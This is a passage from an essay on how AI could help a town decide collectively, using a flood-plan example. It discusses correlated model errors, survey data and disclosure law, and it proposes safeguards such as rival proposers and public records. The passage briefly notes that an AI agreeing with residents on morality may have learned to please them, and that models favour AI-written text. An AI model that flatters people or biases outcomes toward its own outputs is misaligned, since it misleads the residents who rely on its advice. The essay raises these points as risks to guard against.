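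Heidari and Mohseni reply that the failures of current practice are a reason to include more people in deliberation, not to replace it. Defenders of prediction can answer that reformers have promised this for decades, that the nurse is still unrepresented, and that legislatures already make most decisions without asking anyone. Heidari and Mohseni themselves would reserve full deliberation for important matters and let people delegate many routine ones.

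The better reply is that prediction may work worst for the people it is meant to help. The Brazilian models were most accurate for liberal and university-educated participants, and Suchecki and Florès found that models replace individuals with the typical member of their group. A model voting for the nurse might therefore vote as an average nurse would. Atkinson and Saproza's adviser was also skewed. It recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula for matching voters to parties did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW.

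The case for prediction is strongest when people can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient or people who aren't born yet. The nurse can answer, so the town could send her the question at a time that suits her. Until it does, publishing an estimate of what absent residents want would at least show the council that 160 votes may not represent the town. But counting the estimate as votes would make it easier for the town never to ask her.

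### Could an AI know what people ought to want?

A more ambitious claim is that an AI system could know what people ought to want, not just what they do want. Christiano thinks everyone has a fair chance of forming sound beliefs about aims because everyone has experience of living by them, but an AI system might have learned from the recorded experience of millions of people. Whether it could be an expert on aims depends partly on what makes an aim right, which philosophers dispute.

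| View | What makes an aim right | What an AI could be an expert on |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants | The aims themselves, if it can discover those facts |
| Idealised preferences | What people would want if they were well informed and thought clearly | Predicting what they would want |
| Simple expressivism | Nothing, because moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts | Mistaken beliefs and inconsistencies behind people's aims |

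The second view, which many philosophers count as anti-realist, may favour a machine expert more than realism does. A machine that has learned to predict people could, in principle, predict what they would want after years of careful thought. It is much less clear how it would detect moral facts that don't depend on anyone's thoughts. On the third view, an AI system could still tell the residents that their concern for the wetland rests on a mistake about its birds, but it couldn't tell them they were wrong to care about birds.

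Even if realism is true, people would have trouble recognising a moral expert. The philosopher Sarah McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters. Anyone can check a forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but we can't check a record of moral judgements without relying on our own. If an AI system agrees with the residents about morality, it may have learned to please them, and if it disagrees, they can't easily tell whether it is right or malfunctioning.

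Even if people could tell, deferring to someone else about morality would seem strange in a way that deferring about the weather doesn't. McGrath also asks why this is, if both are matters of fact. Alison Hills answers that we want moral understanding as well as correct answers. Someone who believes that clearing the street is wrong only because an expert said so can't explain why it's wrong or work out what follows for the next street. David Enoch defends deference with the example of a man who supports each war when it begins and later concludes that it was unjust, while his friend judges each one correctly from the start. If he ignores his friend about the next war, he risks harming other people in order to make up his own mind.

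Enoch's point is strong, because a flood plan, like a war, mostly affects people other than the one deciding. But people can take an expert seriously without handing over the decision. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat an AI authority's view as evidence to weigh with everything else they know, rather than as a replacement for their own reasons. If a system with a good record objected to clearing the street, the residents would have a reason to reconsider, and its explanation might give them the understanding Hills wants.

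In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some answers to political questions are better than others and that some people know more about them, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that political power needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who the moral experts are. A deeply religious resident and a secular one might both accept that such experts exist but reject each other's choice of expert. Some residents would probably also reject an AI system if the council proposed one as the expert, especially if a company had trained it.

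Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough, because a coin toss would be fair too. He defends democracy as a procedure that people can accept from many points of view and that also tends to make better decisions than chance. His argument depends on people disagreeing about who the expert is. If every reasonable resident came to agree that an AI system judged aims better than they did, the argument would give them much less reason to refuse to be ruled by the system.

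Brennan objects more directly that a patient who ignores her doctor mainly risks her own health, while voters who choose badly impose the results on everyone, including people who voted the other way. A family that drowns because the town ignored good advice has a serious complaint. Estlund can reply that rule by an AI also imposes decisions on people, including those who had good reason to doubt it. The residents would do best to require the council to answer the advice in public. This would make good advice hard to ignore but would not give the adviser the power to decide.

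### What people say about it

In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies public input into AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked them to suppose that AI makes more accurate decisions than humans. Even then, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

People also preferred help to replacement in other answers. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, 8.4% chose a human who decides for them, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. Of the 1,007 people who answered a question about delegation, 26.6% would let an AI represent their arguments and 9.5% would let one attend a meeting in their place. But 36.6% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on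 their behalf than elected representatives, so some of those who reject AI rule apparently do so for reasons other than thinking it would be worse at the job.

The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that the survey doesn't represent the world's population. Respondents were recruited online, and 67% of them were under 35. They may also have struggled to accept the premise that AI would be more accurate. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a court case might say "never" for that reason. Opinions could change as people get used to delegating, or depend on who runs the system. At a workshop on AI and democracy summarised in *Supercooperation*, participants cited survey evidence suggesting that people trust AI more than their political leaders but don't trust AI companies.

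Better sampling still couldn't show that the 65.8% are right. Majorities have been wrong about who should have power, as when they kept women from voting. The survey matters more for Estlund's argument, which depends on what people could reasonably accept. It shows that many people don't accept that accuracy is enough to justify rule by AI, but it doesn't show whether their refusal is reasonable. The survey also can't replace a decision by the people it describes. If 65.8% had instead said that AI should make the rules, anyone persuaded by the election analogy would still want people to vote on it.

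## What arrangements keep the choice of aims with people?

People can keep the final vote and still decide very little. In December 2025, Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, wanted rules for data centres. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how he gave ChatGPT another county's proposed regulations and told it to rewrite them for his city of about 20,000 people. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later, the council voted 3–0 to pass the ordinance, most of which ChatGPT had written, including the standards for water and noise.

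The council later rescinded the ordinance. Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, reports that the ordinance relied on a zoning district the city apparently doesn't have. The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of its fees and called another a mistake. The council could have rejected or changed the draft, but at least one member voted for it without knowing who had written it.

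Several arrangements could give people more control over decisions like this:

| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent proposers | One system misses a good plan | Rival models share many mistakes, so the benefit may be small | More plans to read |
| Anyone can add a plan, and doing nothing stays on the ballot | The proposer controls the menu | Theory, and an experiment in which most people chose an added option | A longer menu |
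| Separate systems for generating, ranking and describing | A system favours its own plans | Models share a preference for AI-written text, so this is only a partial remedy | More work to coordinate |
| Rankings under several sets of weights | Hidden weights decide the winner | Calculations, but no trials with voters | No single answer |
| Neutral or paired wordings | Framing changes votes | Experiments with equivalent descriptions | Longer descriptions |
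| A return to the aims after people see the plans | People forget aims or form them late | Experiments on forgotten aims | Time, and a chance to cheat |
| Published records of assumptions | Nobody can find the value judgements | Mostly legal argument | Staff time |

### Several proposers and an open menu

The river town could give the same aims and weights to several AI systems that can't see one another's plans, much as Buterin would let rival systems compete under simple rules. One system may then propose an option that another leaves out, such as putting houses on stilts.

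Comparing answers from different AI systems helps less if the systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing their answers wouldn't have exposed those mistakes. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. This safeguard may therefore get weaker as models improve.

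*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If $n$ unbiased forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The three models' errors have a correlation of about 0.85, so together the models are worth only about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would be worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from separate research. Surprising events also make everyone wrong in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters would have somewhat correlated errors.

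*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports more encouraging results on 500 calculation problems. The correlations between five models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so one model has more chance of catching another's mistakes. A town could also choose models that differ in how they produce answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studied 703 pairs of models and reports that such differences help predict which ones fail together.

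These studies scored models against known answers, so they don't establish that rival models would overlook the same flood plan. The risk is still large enough that the town should also ask someone who doesn't use AI, such as a retired engineer.

Letting anyone add plans can fill gaps that all the proposers leave, and most people in the experiment by Choi and colleagues chose an added option. The ballot should also include doing nothing for now, so that residents don't have to accept a bad plan when all the plans are bad. This protects them only if they are able to wait.

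Longer menus take more work, since comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons for 5 plans and 190 for 20. Tired residents might choose a familiar plan or simply follow the AI ranking, though we don't know how many flood plans they could compare before doing so. The town could shorten the list by requiring 20 signatures for each plan. Having a model shorten it would be riskier, because the models in the same experiment favoured AI-written additions.

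### Splitting up the work

The system that writes a plan shouldn't also score and describe it. One system could generate plans, another could predict their effects, and a third could describe them without being told who wrote them. This makes it harder for one model's bias to affect every step. But residents' plans could still be at a disadvantage if all the systems are biased toward AI-written text.

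A spreadsheet can do the ranking, so that step doesn't need a language model. The town can also show the ranking under several sets of weights. Whoever picks those sets could leave out one that favours the wetland, so the town should use weights that residents gave.

The descriptions can state both gains and losses, as Druckman's did. If a plan has no neutral description, as with the buyout, the town could let supporters and opponents each write half of the description.

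Someone also has to sort what residents say into a list of aims. Governments already use AI for similar work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, presents a test of this kind of sorting by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge. They looked for themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI, using four methods:

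| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | They caught implied relationships and assumptions that the AI models missed |
| A statistical model grouped words that appear together | 14 rough topics, with no supporting quotations |
| Analysts used a customised ChatGPT with written instructions | 713 labels for passages, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes |
| A script sent every document to a GPT model | 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers cut to 9 |

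All four methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between them, because each makes a different trade-off between speed, cost, depth and human control. Newer models may miss less than the 2024 model they used, but Turobov and Coyle argue that a better model wouldn't settle who should be answerable for the results.

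The cut from 57 themes to 9 matters most for the river town. The researchers had to write criteria for merging themes, and they point out that whoever writes them decides which themes exist. If a system merged "save the oldest street" into "keep people in their homes", a plan to replace the street with modern flats for the same families could get a perfect score. Turobov and Coyle want analysts to develop the themes themselves, follow a written protocol, and have an accountable official approve the method.

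### From the public to experts and back

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested an early way of returning to the public after experts had worked on a policy:

1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learned about an issue, wrote down their views and voted on one another's.
2. GPT-4 turned views with support across demographic groups into draft clauses, and the facilitators chose which to keep.
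3. Experts suggested improvements.
4. Another 250 to 300 people criticised the new version, and the facilitators revised it again.
5. A further 1,000 people voted on the result.

The researchers did this three times, for policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars. Each run took about two weeks, and recruiting participants cost around $10,000 per run. Between 75% and 81% of people supported the final policies, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers compared.

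These figures show that most people found the policies acceptable. The final vote didn't include an alternative, so it couldn't show whether people would have preferred one. The researchers also had no objective measure of quality, so they couldn't tell whether the experts had improved the policies.

The facilitators had a lot of power. They decided how to educate participants, which clauses to include and which edits to make, and they found experts through their personal networks. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased facilitators could make the process less legitimate, and suggest making these decisions more standardised and transparent. A town could also choose its facilitators by lot.

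### Collective control of the adviser

People may also want a say over the AI system itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies collective decisions throughout a system's development, from whether to build it to what data it learns from. The paper treats these as problems in social choice, a field that already has methods for many of them.

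For example, they suggest using medians to set the standards a system must meet. Suppose five neighbourhoods disagree about what share of past floods a system must predict correctly before the town uses it, and propose 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The median is 80%. If the neighbourhood that proposed 90% exaggerates and asks for 100%, the median stays at 80%, but the average rises from 77% to 79%.

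Bachmann and colleagues also propose tests for the finished system. One is participation, which means that nobody should get a worse result because they stated their preferences. If $f$ is the system, $X$ is the question and $P_i$ is what resident $i$ asks for, then

$$f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_n) \succeq_i f(X, P_1, \ldots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \ldots, P_n)$$

where $\succeq_i$ means "is at least as good, according to resident $i$". The town could rerun its ranking without each resident in turn and count how often someone would have done better by staying silent.

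A weighted sum that uses the average of residents' weights always passes the test, because adding one resident's weights can change the winner from the wetland to the wall only if her own weights favour the wall. A language model told to "consider everyone's views" is not guaranteed to pass. A system that ignored everybody would also pass, so the town should also check that large changes in the weights can change the ranking.

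Another test would check whether the same group keeps losing across many decisions. Bachmann and colleagues haven't tried any of these tests on a real system, and they leave open how to decide who counts as affected.

### Values laundering

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) divides the decisions of US government agencies into three types:

| Type of decision | Example | What AI should do |
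|---|---|---|
| Applying set criteria to many cases | Disability benefits | Process applications, flag unusual cases and explain results |
| Making technical rules | Air quality standards | Summarise evidence and make expert judgements easier to check |
| Choosing between contested values | How much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions | Show the trade-offs, winners and losers, but leave the decision to people |

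Caputo warns that if AI settles contested choices by itself, it risks "values laundering", or hiding a value judgement behind apparently neutral calculation. This would happen in the river town if a report called the buyout "optimal" because its default weights left out the oldest street.

Most flood plans combine technical questions, such as how high the water will rise, with choices between values, such as whether to clear a street. An official who classed the whole plan as technical would hide the value choices before the AI system had done anything. Caputo wants AI systems to show legislators the value judgements inside technical work too, such as the discount rate in a cost-benefit analysis, which would partly address this problem.

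He also wants agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for each. A "Model and System Dossier" would record what each AI system does, how the agency tested it, who is responsible for it and how it has changed. If an update significantly changed the results, the agency would have to give notice. The river town could adopt a similar rule and re-rank its old plans whenever it changes models, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new model for a change in residents' aims.

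These are proposals, and Caputo himself describes how much time and work records can take. The US government recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation to change one number in an air quality standard. A town would do better with a record of a few pages that people will read.

### Must a government disclose that AI drafted the options?

US law doesn't clearly require agencies to disclose when AI helped write a rule. Federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the 2025 inventory lists 3,611, but an inventory doesn't identify which rules AI helped to write. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) presents law professor Bridget Dooling's argument that agencies use AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases. People who want to challenge this in court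 therefore don't know which regulations to challenge.

A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the public may already have a right to more information, because agencies must disclose the assumptions and data behind a proposed rule and explain any computer model they use, and these duties could extend to AI. Official advice quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen says only that agencies "might prioritize transparency". Prompts can also be hard to obtain. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their AI use.

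The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general rule. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose when AI generated a text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. But it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, so most council papers would probably be exempt.

American towns mostly decide for themselves how to use AI. Transformer reports that state guidelines are largely voluntary and that most cities have no standards. Some still disclose their use of AI. Clearfield, Utah, has published minutes that name the AI tools used to write them, according to the Florida League of Cities' *city spotlights meetings and minutes* (2025).

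Detection software is a poor substitute for disclosure. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reports that a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, used such software to argue that AI had written all or part of four proposals by two colleagues. One of the colleagues replied that the commissioner had mistaken "a software-generated probability for proof".

Residents wouldn't learn much from an "AI-assisted" label either. They would learn more from the instructions the town gave the system, the weights it used and the plans it rejected.

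### The river town, from first meeting to final vote

The town could combine these arrangements as follows:

1. At the first meeting, residents agree on the question, the scoring scales, the voting rule and the date when the menu will close. They choose a panel of 12 residents by lot to run the process.
2. Residents privately list and weight their aims before seeing any plans. An AI system prompts them with categories and groups the answers. The panel writes the rule for merging aims and publishes the original answers.
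3. Two AI systems from different companies propose plans, and so does an engineer who works without AI. Any resident with 20 signatures can add another. The panel adds "do nothing for two years".
4. A third AI system predicts each plan's effects and gives a range for each prediction. The engineer checks the most important figures against the town's own records, and a spreadsheet ranks the plans.
5. At the second meeting, residents see the rankings under several sets of weights, along with side effects that nobody listed. They privately revise their aims and record why.
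6. The proposers get one more round, and the menu closes.
7. The panel describes every plan in the same format, with its gains and losses. It tests two wordings on separate random groups of 100 residents, since the experiments on steering show how much presentation can matter.
8. Residents rank the plans on a ballot. The town publishes the result, the forecasts and the AI versions it used, and sets a date to compare the forecasts with what happened.

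Suppose residents fall into three groups, which give safety a weight of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 and split the rest equally between low cost and keeping homes. In the first round, the buyout ranks first under the first group's weights, the wall under the second's and the wetland under the third's. At the second meeting, residents discover the threat to the oldest street. They give preserving it a weight of 0.1 and reduce the other weights so that they all still add up to 1. One resident then proposes combining a low wall with a smaller wetland.

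| Plan | Safety | Low cost | Homes kept | Oldest street | Total, safety first weighted 0.8 | Total, safety first weighted 0.6 | Total, safety first weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | **0.84** | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Buyout | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Wetland | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Houses on stilts | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
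| Low wall and wetland | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 | **0.78** | **0.77** |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The combined plan ranks first for two groups and second for the other. It would not have reached the ballot if the town had stopped after the first round. The residents can still vote for the wall, perhaps because they don't trust the score for a wetland that nobody has built yet.

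If the town paid 200 residents $15 an hour for six hours each, this process would cost $18,000, plus staff time. That is little compared with the price of a flood wall but far too much for choosing a park bench. The town would need a simpler version for small or easily reversed decisions.

The procedure also depends on people checking the AI systems' work themselves. If the engineer, the panel and the residents all ask the same model whether a forecast looks right, they have made only one check. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies how local governments use AI, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading or adapting it. Researchers have measured the errors that models share, but we can only guess how often those errors would cause a council's review to miss a mistake.

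The town could measure this itself. Before the second meeting, the clerk could put ten deliberate mistakes into a practice copy of the forecasts and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only two, the town should improve its review before relying on the real forecasts.
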